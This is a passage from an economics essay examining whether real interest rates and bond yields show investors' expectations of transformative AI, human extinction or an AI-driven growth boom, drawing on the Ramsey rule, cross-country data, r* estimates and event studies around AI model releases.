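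Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using interest rates to forecast transformative AI in a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and developed the idea in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They argue that people who expect to be either dead or much richer have little reason to save. Fewer people then want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates should rise.

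### The interest-rate rule

Consider a household that can either spend a dollar now or lend it for a year at a real interest rate r. The choice depends on four quantities:

- ρ is impatience, the rate at which the household discounts the future just because it comes later;
- h is the extinction hazard, the chance that humanity dies out during the year;
- g is the growth of the household's consumption over the year;
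- γ is its aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 1, a dollar matters half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If γ is 2, it matters a quarter as much.

Lending turns $1 into 1 + r dollars next year. Impatience divides the value of each of those dollars by 1 + ρ, and growth divides it by (1 + g)^γ, because the household will be richer. The household survives to spend the money with probability 1 − h. Lending is therefore exactly as good as spending when

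(1 + r) × (1 − h) / ((1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ) = 1

If the left side is above 1, households want to lend more, and their competition pushes r down. If it is below 1, they want to lend less, and borrowers have to offer more. The rate settles where

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − h)

When the percentages are small, multiplying these factors is almost the same as adding the percentages:

r ≈ ρ + h + γ × g

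Economists call this the Ramsey rule and usually include the risk of death in ρ. With 1% impatience, γ = 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, which Chow and colleagues consider close to the level in rich countries. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, the same rule gives 31%. Real rates never exceeded 5% in the historical data from their original post.

Economists disagree about γ, and Chow and colleagues mention a usual range equivalent to 0.5 to 5. The table keeps impatience at 1% and uses the exact formula.

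| Aversion to uneven consumption (γ) | Real rate with 1% growth | Real rate with 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 31% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 71% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 275% |

### Uncertain growth

The table assumes that everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. If they don't, they save more as a precaution, because a dollar matters most in the futures where they end up poor. This lowers the interest rate. When the uncertainty about growth follows a bell curve, the rule becomes

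r ≈ ρ + h + γ × g − ½ × γ² × variance of growth

In ordinary times the last term is small. If γ is 1 and growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the term lowers the rate by 0.02 points. But AI could make growth much harder to predict. A standard deviation of 20 points would lower the rate by 2 points, or by 8 points if γ is 2. News about AI that raises expected growth can therefore lower interest rates if it also raises uncertainty enough.

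A bell curve also poorly describes a future in which AI either transforms the economy or doesn't. Suppose the economy has a 10% chance of growing by 30% a year for the next decade, and otherwise grows by 1% a year. Average growth is 3.9%, so the simple rule gives a ten-year real yield of 4.9%. The correct yield, with γ = 1 and 1% impatience, is 3.0%, only one percentage point more than if the boom were impossible.

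In the tenth of possible futures where the boom happens, people become so rich that an extra dollar is worth very little to them, so the bond loses most of its value. Faster growth can remove only the little value that remains. Even if growth in the boom were 60% a year, the yield would rise only to 3.1%. The probability of the boom therefore affects the yield much more than its size does.

### From a probability to a yield

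As with a NO share on extinction, a probability q that humanity dies out before a bond pays multiplies its price by 1 − q. For a bond that makes a single payment in T years, the annual yield therefore rises by

−ln(1 − q) / T

if interest compounds continuously. In percentage points, this comes to:

| Chance of extinction before the bond pays | Rise in the 10-year yield | Rise in the 30-year yield |
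|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 2.31 |

If investors shared Hubinger's view that AI has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the ten-year real yield should be more than a percentage point higher than it would be without that risk. The 2022 tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 were much lower, at 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts. Spread evenly over the 78 years, these risks would add only about half a basis point and 4 basis points to yields, respectively. It would be hard to tell from bond prices, even perfectly efficient ones, which of these two groups investors agree with.

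Comparing the yields of bonds with different maturities can help show when the risk falls. If the whole 10% falls within the next decade, the ten-year yield rises by 1.05 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.35. If the risk is spread evenly over 30 years, both rise by 0.35. Long and short yields also differ for other reasons, so this comparison is a weak guide to timing unless the risk is large.

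### Abundance and survivable disasters

Unlimited abundance would make a bond as worthless to its owner as extinction would. Write a for the probability of such abundance before the bond pays. The yield then rises by

−ln(1 − q − a) / T

so only the sum of q and a matters. A ten-year yield that is 1.05 points higher could mean a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of unlimited abundance, or 5% of each. Andrews and Farboodi handle this by giving their model a single uncertain date after which asset prices no longer matter to anyone, for either reason.

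Limited growth can raise yields nearly as much as extinction risk does. A 10% chance of a full decade of 30% growth adds 0.96 points to the ten-year yield if γ is 1, and 1.05 points if γ is 2. But growth takes time to make people rich. If the boom starts two years before the bond pays, the same 10% chance adds 0.40 points (with γ = 1), whereas a 10% chance of extinction in those two years would still add 1.05. If people expected AI to arrive suddenly, the yield on a short bond would therefore reflect extinction risk more than growth.

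A survivable disaster has the opposite effect. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, a 10% chance of a disaster that halves everyone's consumption, and an 80% chance of neither. If γ is 1, a dollar is worth nothing after extinction and twice as much as usual after the disaster. On average it is worth

0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1

which is exactly what it would be worth with no risk at all. If the government still pays its debts after the disaster, the yield doesn't change. An unchanged yield could therefore hide a one-in-five chance of catastrophe or extinction.

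### When saving less changes growth

The conversions also assume, as Chow and colleagues do for simplicity, that people's fears don't change the path of total consumption. One household can easily spend more now by saving less, but all households can do so at once only if the economy shifts resources away from investment, for example by producing more restaurant meals and fewer factory machines.

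Consumption then starts higher and grows more slowly, which lowers γ × g and cancels part of the rise in the interest rate. If new investment earned the same return however much people invested, the cancellation would be complete and the rate wouldn't change. The 1.05-point rise for a 10% risk leaves out this cancellation, so the actual rise could be smaller.

### Does the rule hold in other models?

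The rule treats the economy as one household, but the result doesn't depend on that. In one model that Chow and colleagues discuss, households save as a precaution against losing their own income. This saving lowers the interest rate by a fixed amount, but an extra percentage point of growth still raises the rate by as much as it does under the rule. In another, each generation lives for two periods and saves for its old age. With γ = 1, an extra point of growth again raises the rate by one point.

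They also describe cases in which real interest rates might not rise. If people care only about how much they consume compared with everyone else, and growth enriches everybody equally, an extra dollar is worth as much to them as before and the interest rate doesn't change. The same can happen if AI keeps creating new goods that people badly want. And if households don't expect the change, they won't save less in advance, although interest rates can still respond if investors do expect it.

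The first two exceptions apply to growth but not to extinction, because people gain nothing from status or new goods after they die. If one of them held, a rise in yields would be a clearer sign of extinction risk. Some models, including the one in Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), go further and predict that AI would lower interest rates while speeding up growth.

### Evidence that growth raises real rates

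Testing the rule requires long-term interest rates, because over a year or two, changes in rates often cause changes in growth rather than the reverse. When a central bank raises rates, people spend less and growth falls.

It also requires a good measure of expected inflation. Many earlier studies subtracted a forecast based on past inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues point out that in September 2023, US prices had risen by 3.7% over the previous year, but professional forecasters expected inflation of only 2.7% for the year ahead. Using the first figure would make the real interest rate look one percentage point too low.

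They avoid the problem with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, whose records start between 1985 and 1999. They plot each year-end real yield against economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth.

This is weaker evidence than the number of points on the graphs suggests. Ten-year periods that start in consecutive years share nine of their years, and the four economies tend to speed up and slow down together. The US data up to 2022 contain only two separate decades. Populations also aged during this time, which could have lowered both growth and interest rates. The original post also compares bond yields with growth, neither adjusted for inflation, in 39 countries since 1954. These rise together too, but inflation raises both, so this could happen even if real rates and real growth were unrelated.

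A second test uses what people expected at the time. Chow and colleagues use surveys from 89 countries in which Consensus Economics regularly asks professional forecasters about growth and inflation over the next ten years. They measure real rates both from inflation-linked bonds and by subtracting the inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields. They then deduct an estimate of government default risk.

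The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rose with each extra point of expected growth. It has separate columns for growth in consumption, which is what the theory is about, and growth in GDP.

| Comparison | Inflation-linked, consumption | Inflation-linked, GDP | Ordinary bonds, consumption | Ordinary bonds, GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
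| Changes over two years | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Changes over five years | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

All 16 estimates are positive, and 15 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the estimates based on changes more than those based on levels, because errors in measuring a country's default risk partly cancel in changes. The estimates based on changes average 0.53.

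This number is γ in the simple rule. If γ were 0.53, 30% growth would bring a real interest rate of about 16% instead of 31%. A possible boom would also have a weaker effect. A 10% chance of a decade of 30% growth would add 0.77 percentage points to the ten-year yield, compared with 1.05 for the same chance of extinction.

But expected growth explains little of the variation in interest rates, at most 10% in the comparisons of changes. The estimates also don't establish causation. Heavy government borrowing, for example, might raise both growth forecasts and interest rates.

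The data also don't include anything like transformative AI. To limit the influence of outliers, Chow and colleagues drop cases where the ten-year growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys. The signs of the estimates don't change when they include these cases, but going from half a point to 29 points is still an enormous extrapolation.

Studies disagree about how growth relates to real interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi list five earlier studies that found a modest or negative link, and attribute the difference to those studies' use of shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation. They report that the June 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues still finds a positive link between real rates and both expected and actual growth.

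### Patents as a source of growth news

Chow and colleagues also planned a test that would come closer to showing causation. A new patent can raise expectations of future growth without otherwise affecting interest rates today. If real rates rise after a burst of valuable patents, growth expectations are the likely reason. They report this result in the introduction to the 2023 paper, but the section on patents contains no estimates and ends with "In progress". They still write that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates in the abstract of a December 2024 version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, but they mention only the cross-country data there.

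Other research suggests that the approach could work. *Patents, News, and Business Cycles* uses US patent applications to identify news about future technology. Output, consumption and investment all rise after such news, well before productivity does. In an earlier version of the paper, Miranda-Agrippino and Hacioglu found that share prices react at once, while consumers take much longer to change their expectations. If households are as slow to notice what AI will do, any early rise in interest rates would have to come from professional investors.

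### Evidence that fear of death reduces saving

Nobody can check whether interest rates follow the risk of extinction, because nobody knows how that risk has changed over time. Chow and colleagues therefore look at whether people save less when they expect to die sooner.

The most convincing of the cited studies are from Malawi. When a new AIDS treatment reached some areas before others, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. Better health could also have raised their incomes, which might explain the change, but a second study avoids this problem. Researchers told people who were too pessimistic about their life expectancy how long they were likely to live, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock.

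In the United States, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In a 2019 survey, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that Americans who are pessimistic about their survival save a smaller share of their income. This held after they controlled for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background, but pessimists could still differ in other ways.

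Nuclear war is a closer analogy to extinction because it threatens everyone at once. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, argued that the threat shortened Americans' planning horizons and made them less willing to put off consumption. He tested this by adding a measure of the perceived threat to a standard equation for saving in the postwar United States. He later compared 19 rich countries in the 1980s and found tentative evidence that those with more fear of nuclear war saved less.

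Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, even after the researchers controlled for many economic and psychological differences. They describe this as broadly consistent with the evidence over time and across countries. (The 2023 paper by Chow and colleagues reports the survey result with the opposite sign, but their original post has it right.)

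These findings don't apply directly to extinction, because many people would survive a nuclear war. Survivors might badly need savings, which is a reason to save more. But a war could also destroy banks and houses, so even someone who expected to survive might see little point in saving. We can't tell from the surveys whether people saved less because they feared death or because they feared losing their money.

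### People who expected the end of the world

One experiment studied a belief much closer to extinction. The radio preacher Harold Camping predicted that the Rapture would come on May 21, 2011, and that God would destroy the world five months later. In the weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012), in *The Economics of Faith*, offered his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum four weeks later, after the predicted Rapture. Almost all of them preferred the $5 to any amount up to $500. Seventh-day Adventists, who have similar beliefs but attached no importance to the date, were about as patient as people in ordinary laboratory studies.

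Turning down $500 for $5 makes sense only if the chance of being able to use the $500 is about 1% or less. Camping's followers evidently meant what they said, and they treated money after the end as worthless, as the theory assumes. It would be worthless to them whether they went to heaven or stayed behind to suffer, so their choices couldn't show which of the two they expected. Bond yields likewise can't show whether investors expect abundance or extinction.

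But Camping's followers were nearly certain. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction still has to plan mostly for survival, so the theory predicts only a small change in their saving. Suppose a household with γ = 1 divides its income between this decade and the next, and would normally save half. A 10% chance of extinction before the next decade lowers the best share to save to 47%. A survey of a few hundred people could easily miss a change that small.

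Extinction risk could reduce saving more than an equal risk to one person's life, because someone who expects to die early may still save for their children, but has no such reason if the children will die too. Extinction risk would also affect every saver at once, whereas one person with Huntington's disease can stop saving without affecting interest rates.

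## What today's real interest rates show, and whether investors could be wrong

Chow and colleagues first posted their argument in January 2023, when long-term real interest rates were low. From this, they concluded that investors thought extinction and an AI boom were both very unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years. Real rates have risen a lot since then.

| Inflation-linked government bond | Early 2023 | Late 2026 | Rise |
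|---|---|---|---|
| US, 10 years | 1.29% | 2.91% | 1.62 points |
| US, 30 years | 1.42% | 3.28% | 1.86 points |
| UK, about 10 years | −0.2% | 1.73% | 1.9 points |

The early US figures are averages for January 2023, from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2025) and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). The later figures are for December 2, 2026, from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026), which lists the 20-year yield at 3.14%. That yield averaged 2.50% in May, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 20-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

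The earlier British figure comes from Chow and colleagues and is for the end of 2022. The later one is for a bond due in 2035 that the UK Debt Management Office (2026) auctioned in August. British bonds are linked to a price index that usually rises faster than the US one, so the change in their yields is easier to interpret than the level.

### From a yield back to a probability

If one percentage point of yield is due entirely to investors expecting extinction or unlimited abundance, it corresponds to a 9.5% chance of either within 10 years, 18% within 20 years and 26% within 30. On the same assumption, the whole rise in US yields since January 2023 would correspond to a chance of about 15% within 10 years and 42% within 30.

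But these figures assume that yields were normal in January 2023 and that only AI has changed them since. The table shows how much the ten-year figure depends on what the yield would be without AI.

| Ten-year real yield without AI | Left to explain | Implied chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| −1.07% (August 2021, the low point) | 3.98 points | 33% |
| 0.14% (December 2019, before the pandemic) | 2.77 points | 24% |
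| 1.29% (January 2023) | 1.62 points | 15% |
| 2.29% (January 2003) | 0.62 points | 6% |
| 2.8% (the model in the original post) | 0.11 points | 1% |
| 3.0% (1% impatience, 2% growth, γ = 1) | nothing | 0% |

None of these baselines is absurd. The last two come from the same theory that links AI to interest rates, and they leave almost none of today's yield to attribute to AI. If the normal rate were above 3%, the remainder would be negative, which would mean that something else, such as fear of a survivable disaster, was pulling yields down. Yields can also be high for reasons unrelated to the distant future. In November 2008 the ten-year real yield averaged 2.89%, almost the same as now, because investors in the financial crisis were selling all kinds of assets for cash.

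Comparing maturities provides some evidence that doesn't depend on choosing a normal rate for each one. Since January 2023, the 30-year yield has risen more than the ten-year yield. If AI explained both rises in full, investors would have raised their estimate of the annual chance of extinction or abundance by about 1.6 percentage points for the next ten years and about 1.9 points for the 20 years after that. People who worry about AI mostly expect the danger to come sooner, and that expectation would raise the ten-year yield more than the 30-year yield. A boom that takes time to make people rich would fit the pattern somewhat better, and so would worries about government debt.

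### Why the long-run real rate has risen since 2020

Economists who study the long-run level of interest rates usually try to estimate the natural rate, or r*, which is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Most US estimates of r* fell for decades but have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. People most often attribute the rise to growing government debt and to expectations that AI will raise productivity.

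Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tested both explanations. They estimated r* daily with four models that extract it from bond prices. A long-term yield includes the short-term rates that investors expect, plus an extra return for holding a long bond. TIPS yields also include an extra return for holding a bond that is harder to sell. All four models remove the first extra return, and two also remove the second. The remainder, their estimate of r*, is the average real short-term rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead.

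They then listed 52 dates with news about US government finances, such as election results and official cost estimates for new laws, and 26 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. For each list, they added up the changes in r* on the day before each event, the day itself and the day after. They did the same for meetings at which the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets interest rates. If AI news had pushed r* up, the total for the AI dates should account for much of the rise.

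The table shows changes from each estimate's low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, in basis points.

| Days counted | Average of the four estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 | +96 to +147 |
| Around news on government finances | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI model releases | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Around Fed meetings | −23 | −39 to −6 |

News about government finances accounts for about a fifth of the rise in r*, though the effect isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Christensen and Rudebusch think even a fifth is probably too high, because they were generous about which events to include. r* fell around AI releases, and the fall was statistically significant at the 10% level for three of the four estimates. r* rose by about 144 basis points on days with none of these events, ignoring any overlap between the event windows. Christensen and Rudebusch call the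 rise a puzzle.

They included Fed meetings because earlier research had found that almost the entire fall in long-term US yields between 1989 and 2021 took place in the three days around each meeting. Investors may have used the meetings to update their views on everything else. If they still did, news about AI could move yields around Fed meetings instead of on the release dates. But since 2020, yields have tended to fall around Fed meetings while rising overall.

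The result is good evidence that investors did not raise their long-run forecasts each time a better model came out. It is weaker evidence that AI had no upward effect on yields at all. Yields respond to surprises, so a model that investors expected wouldn't move them, and a slightly disappointing one could lower them even as expectations rose over the year. Investors may also learn about AI gradually, from company earnings or from using it at work. Companies also borrow to build AI on dates other than model releases. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview, Halperin mentions a bond of about $27 billion that Meta issued to help pay for data centers. He thinks such borrowing is probably already raising interest rates.

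The four models also disagree, and on a typical day their estimates of r* span about a percentage point. An error of that size in the normal rate would be enough to falsely suggest, or to hide, a 9.5% chance of extinction within ten years.

Government debt may matter more for bond yields than for r*. Projected US debt rose by about 20 percentage points of GDP over the period. Around the 52 news dates, the yield on ordinary ten-year bonds rose by a total of 65 basis points, or about 3 for each extra point of debt, which is in line with earlier research. The r* estimates rose by only 0.3 to 1.5 basis points per point of debt. Some of the rise in yields could therefore be the extra return investors want for holding a growing supply of long bonds. Converting the whole rise into a probability of extinction would then wrongly include that extra return.

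### Barr and Warsh

Fed officials disagree about whether AI should raise or lower the natural rate. Governor Michael Barr argues that it should rise, because companies will invest heavily to use AI and households will save less if they expect higher wages. He says he modestly raised his long-run estimate in 2025 because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, has called AI "structurally disinflationary". He thinks AI will let the economy produce so much more that the Fed can keep real interest rates lower for some time without causing inflation. Christensen and Rudebusch take this to imply a lower natural rate.

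Warsh and Barr could both be right, about different periods. If production grows faster than spending for a few years, the Fed may be able to keep rates low, but the long-run rate still depends on how much people want to save and invest. Barr's argument is close to the interest-rate rule. The fall in r* around AI releases fits Warsh's view better, although Christensen and Rudebusch found no evidence in saving rates or professional inflation forecasts favoring that explanation over its rivals.

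### The jump in 2026

The study by Christensen and Rudebusch ends in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the latest rise. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) shows that most of the increase in the ten-year Treasury yield between late February and late September 2026 was in the real yield. Higher expected inflation can't directly explain a rise in the real yield, but the Fed's likely response to inflation can. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* reports that investors were increasingly nervous that rising inflation would force the Fed to raise rates. The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models and found that expectations of future short-term rates explained much of the year's rise in ten-year yields, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026).

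A few years of tight policy would raise the yield on a five-year bond much more than the yield on a 30-year bond. But the 30-year real yield rose from an average of 2.59% in January 2026 to 3.28% on December 2, so investors must also have come to expect higher rates long after the current bout of inflation ends, or to want a larger reward for holding long bonds. AI could be part of the reason, but the timing of the rise doesn't favor it over other explanations.

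### Is transformative AI far off, or are investors wrong?

In their original post, Chow and colleagues argued that either investors are well informed and transformative AI is probably decades away, or investors are badly wrong and people who know better can profit.

To show how large the mistake would be, they put forecasts of AI into a version of the interest-rate rule. In their model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. At that point, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year. The table shows how much the prospect of transformative AI adds to the 30-year real interest rate.

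| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The chance that AI kills everyone hardly affects the model's predicted interest rate. With the 45% forecast, raising that chance from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The model therefore tests whether investors expect transformative AI, but is almost useless for finding out whether they expect to survive it.

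At the end of 2022, the 30-year real yield was 1.6%, below the 2.8% that the model predicts with no AI at all. Chow and colleagues argued that the yield level the model predicts is unreliable and that the changes it predicts are more informative. The yield has risen by 1.86 percentage points since January 2023. If AI caused all of that rise, and investors had previously given transformative AI no chance, the model would put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at roughly 30%. Yields are therefore no longer too low for investors to be taking that possibility seriously. They are still far too low for the last two rows of the table, unless the interest-rate rule fails.

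Halperin was more cautious in March 2026 than in the original post. The 30-year yield was 2.75%, which he described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks interest rates can rule out a confident expectation of 30% growth in the near future, but would be a poor guide to whether growth will rise to 5%, which would already be astounding for the United States.

This is also how Halperin explains why interest rates don't reflect Silicon Valley's expectations. People in San Francisco have told him that AI will soon bring either enormous wealth or extinction, and they have put tens of billions of dollars and their own careers behind those beliefs. Most investors apparently disagree. Halperin doesn't think either side has to go bankrupt for the disagreement to end. AI companies could keep growing very quickly and produce a boom like that of the late 1990s, which would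 reward their investors even if economic growth never came near 30%. He thinks such growth is possible in the longer run, perhaps 20 years from now.

### Can investors foresee something strange?

Yudkowsky objects that markets don't predict strange events. Prices are most trustworthy when many people have made similar bets before, leaving good forecasters with more money and bad ones with less. Nobody has gained or lost money by forecasting human extinction, and no transformation since the industrial revolution has been as large.

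Chow and colleagues defend investors with two examples of surprising insight. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before any definitive information was public. And in 1954, after the US government announced its first hydrogen bomb tests, lithium producers' shares rose by 461%, while those of companies producing other candidate metals barely moved. The use of lithium in the bomb was secret, but the economist Armen Alchian worked it out from the share prices. He circulated a paper on it at the research institute RAND, whose leaders suppressed the paper.

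These examples show that investors can uncover hidden facts, but in both cases the event had already happened, some people knew the answer, and investors could profit within days or months. No insider knows whether AI will cause extinction. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that any test of whether a price is right requires a theory of what the price should be. A low real yield could therefore mean that investors have overlooked AI or that the interest-rate rule is wrong.

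In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published an essay, written as if from June 2028, in which AI replaces office workers and spending collapses. It spread widely and share prices fell, though the essay may not have been the cause. Halperin sees this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but it could also be a reason to doubt their judgment. He found the essay's economics unconvincing, because someone has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces. If a flawed story with no new facts moved share prices, many investors can't have thought the subject through before.

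The early weeks of COVID-19 are a better test, because the threat was public and the outcome is known. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, 2020, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. US share prices still reached a record high on February 19, then fell by about a third by March 23. Investors reacted at least a few weeks later than the people who took the virus seriously in January.

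Bond investors reacted a little earlier. The 30-year US real yield averaged 0.52% in December 2019, 0.43% in January, 0.29% in February, 0.16% in March and −0.12% in April, according to FRED. Fear of a survivable disaster would be expected to lower yields, though by March the Fed was also cutting rates and buying bonds.

Investors' slow reaction in January may have been reasonable. Health authorities had contained SARS, a related virus, in 2003, and prices that allowed for a good chance of containment would look too high once containment had failed. But investors had seen pandemics before and could watch this one spread from day to day. They have less to go on with AI. The episode also suggests that they would correct their mistake quickly once the danger became obvious, but this would help someone betting on a catastrophe only if it unfolded slowly.

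In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI. Professional investors may well have made the same mistake.

If investors underestimated AI progress, low interest rates in 2023 are weaker evidence that transformative AI was far away. But investors could underestimate progress without underestimating the risk of extinction, because AI could become more capable than they expected without causing extinction.

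### Whether a worried minority could move the price

Even if most investors overlook AI, a few well-informed ones might still correct the price. Chow and colleagues argue that these investors would have an enormous incentive to do so and are unlikely to ignore it. Privately held US Treasuries are worth $17 trillion and lose about 4% of their value when real rates rise by one percentage point, so a three-point rise would cut their value by about $2 trillion. Even if only the rates on bonds longer than ten years rose, at least $1 trillion would be at stake.

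How much a group can move yields depends on how much it can sell. Turko and Preston (2026), in *How elastic is the gilt market?*, estimate that if investors sold 1% of all UK government bonds, the ten-year yield would rise by about 3.2 basis points. If larger sales had a proportional effect, raising the yield by one percentage point would require selling about 31% of the market. The same share of the $17 trillion US market would be over $5 trillion, though sales of US Treasuries seem to have a larger effect, so smaller sales might be enough. Selling Treasuries worth the tens of billions that Silicon Valley has invested in AI would raise their yields by a basis point or two.

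If traders have logarithmic utility, a bond's price depends on their average belief, weighted by wealth. Suppose people who see a 50% chance of extinction within ten years own 1% of all wealth, and everyone else sees no risk. The weighted average is then 0.5%, which adds about 0.05 percentage points to the ten-year yield. To add one percentage point, they would need to own 19% of all wealth. Nobody has measured how much people with such beliefs own, but it is probably far less than that.

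Both calculations assume that other investors learn nothing from the trades. If they thought the sellers knew something they didn't, yields would rise further. But the Treasury market is so large that other investors would find it hard to tell that a few billion dollars of sales had anything to do with AI.

The group is also likely to become less important over time. Like traders who bet on extinction in prediction markets, its members own a falling share of wealth for as long as humanity survives, in their case because they save less.

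People who expect a boom can bet against bonds or buy shares in companies that would profit from AI. If they are right, the shares may return many times the stake, so they have little reason to spend their limited capital correcting bond prices. This could explain why investors have put so much money behind Silicon Valley's beliefs with little visible effect on Treasuries.

### Cowen's challenge

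The economist Tyler Cowen challenges people to act on their forecasts of catastrophe by borrowing money or shorting the market. Shorting a bond means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, which is profitable if the price has fallen. If worried people do neither, one might suspect they don't really believe their own forecasts.

Some investors have shorted long-term bonds. Chow and colleagues mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote publicly about being short 30-year government bonds. Anyone who started shorting long-term bonds in January 2023 would have done well, since a 30-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment lost about a third of its real value by December 2026. But nobody knows how much of the rise in yields came from AI, so the profit is poor evidence that the short seller was right about AI.

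Timing matters a great deal to someone who has to survive temporary losses. The 30-year real yield averaged 2.48% in October 2023 and 1.95% in December. Chow and colleagues use the example of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds, which gains about 20% when yields fall by one percentage point. Someone who shorted it in October would have lost about 11% in two months, or a third of their money with threefold leverage. Yields also fell for most of the 12 years after February 2010, when the 30-year real yield was 2.16%. If someone had shorted a 30-year inflation-linked bond that month, it would have roughly doubled in real value by November 2021, and their broker would have kept demanding more collateral.

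A short seller also needs other investors to change their minds while there is still time to spend the profit. Chow and colleagues concede that this may never happen if AI kills everyone overnight. They reply that anyone who refuses to short for this reason must believe both that the end will be sudden and that investors won't see it coming. Yudkowsky believes roughly that, so refusing to short is consistent with his views. Refusing is harder to justify for someone who expects several years of increasingly alarming events.

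Borrowing doesn't have this problem, because the borrower has the money from the start. In an extreme example from the original post, a person who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year should be willing to pay any interest rate up to 100%. At more common levels of worry, the case for borrowing is weak. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years justifies paying only about one extra percentage point of interest a year. US banks currently charge their best customers 7.00%, while the government pays 5.07% on a ten-year bond, according to the Federal Reserve. For someone otherwise content to save at the government's rate, borrowing at the bank's rate makes sense only if they put the chance of extinction within ten years at 17% or more.

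So people who share Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% can sincerely believe it and still have no reason to take out a loan. They should save slightly less, which an outsider wouldn't notice. The challenge is fairer to people who put the risk at 50% or higher, but many of them can't borrow much, because banks lend against income and property, as Colbourn found when he applied for a mortgage. However worried they are, people who own no bonds and can't get a loan can't affect interest rates, while an investor who sees no danger can put all their money into bonds.

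## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

Nobody knows what real yields would be without AI, so their level is a poor guide to how likely investors think extinction or an AI boom is. Changes over a few weeks are easier to interpret, because slow influences such as an aging population barely change in that time. Economists often measure such changes with event studies, adding up or averaging a price's movements around dates with similar news, as Christensen and Rudebusch did. Unrelated news raises the price on some dates and lowers it on others, so its effects mostly cancel out over enough dates.

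An event study measures how much investors' beliefs changed, not what they were before the release. If a release raised the ten-year real yield by 10 basis points, investors might have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance within ten years by about one percentage point. The yield would rise by nearly the same amount whether their estimate started at 1% or at 10%. If they raised it by only a tenth of a percentage point, the yield would rise by one basis point, which would be very hard to detect.

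Long-term yields have tended to fall when new AI models are released. According to the interest-rate rule, they should rise if a release makes transformative AI seem closer, whether investors expect a boom or fear extinction.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study by Andrews and Farboodi covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main series of models. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models ranked most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

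They measure how yields changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 trading days after it, and repeat the analysis with 30 days on each side. They start measuring before the release because some outsiders see models early. For example, METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did.

These long windows overlap, especially in 2025, which has 16 of the 30 dates. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 was a day old and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was four trading days old. A simple average would count that day's yield change three times. Andrews and Farboodi instead use a regression that splits each day's change among all the releases whose windows include it. With 15-day windows, it treats the change on November 18 as

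effect on the release day + effect one day later + effect four days later + other news

The regression estimates the daily effects that best fit the whole period, and their sum across the window is the total response to a typical release. This fully corrects for overlapping windows only if every release has the same effect and the effects add together. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this limit but think an imperfect correction is better than ignoring the overlap.

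### Telling a reaction from chance

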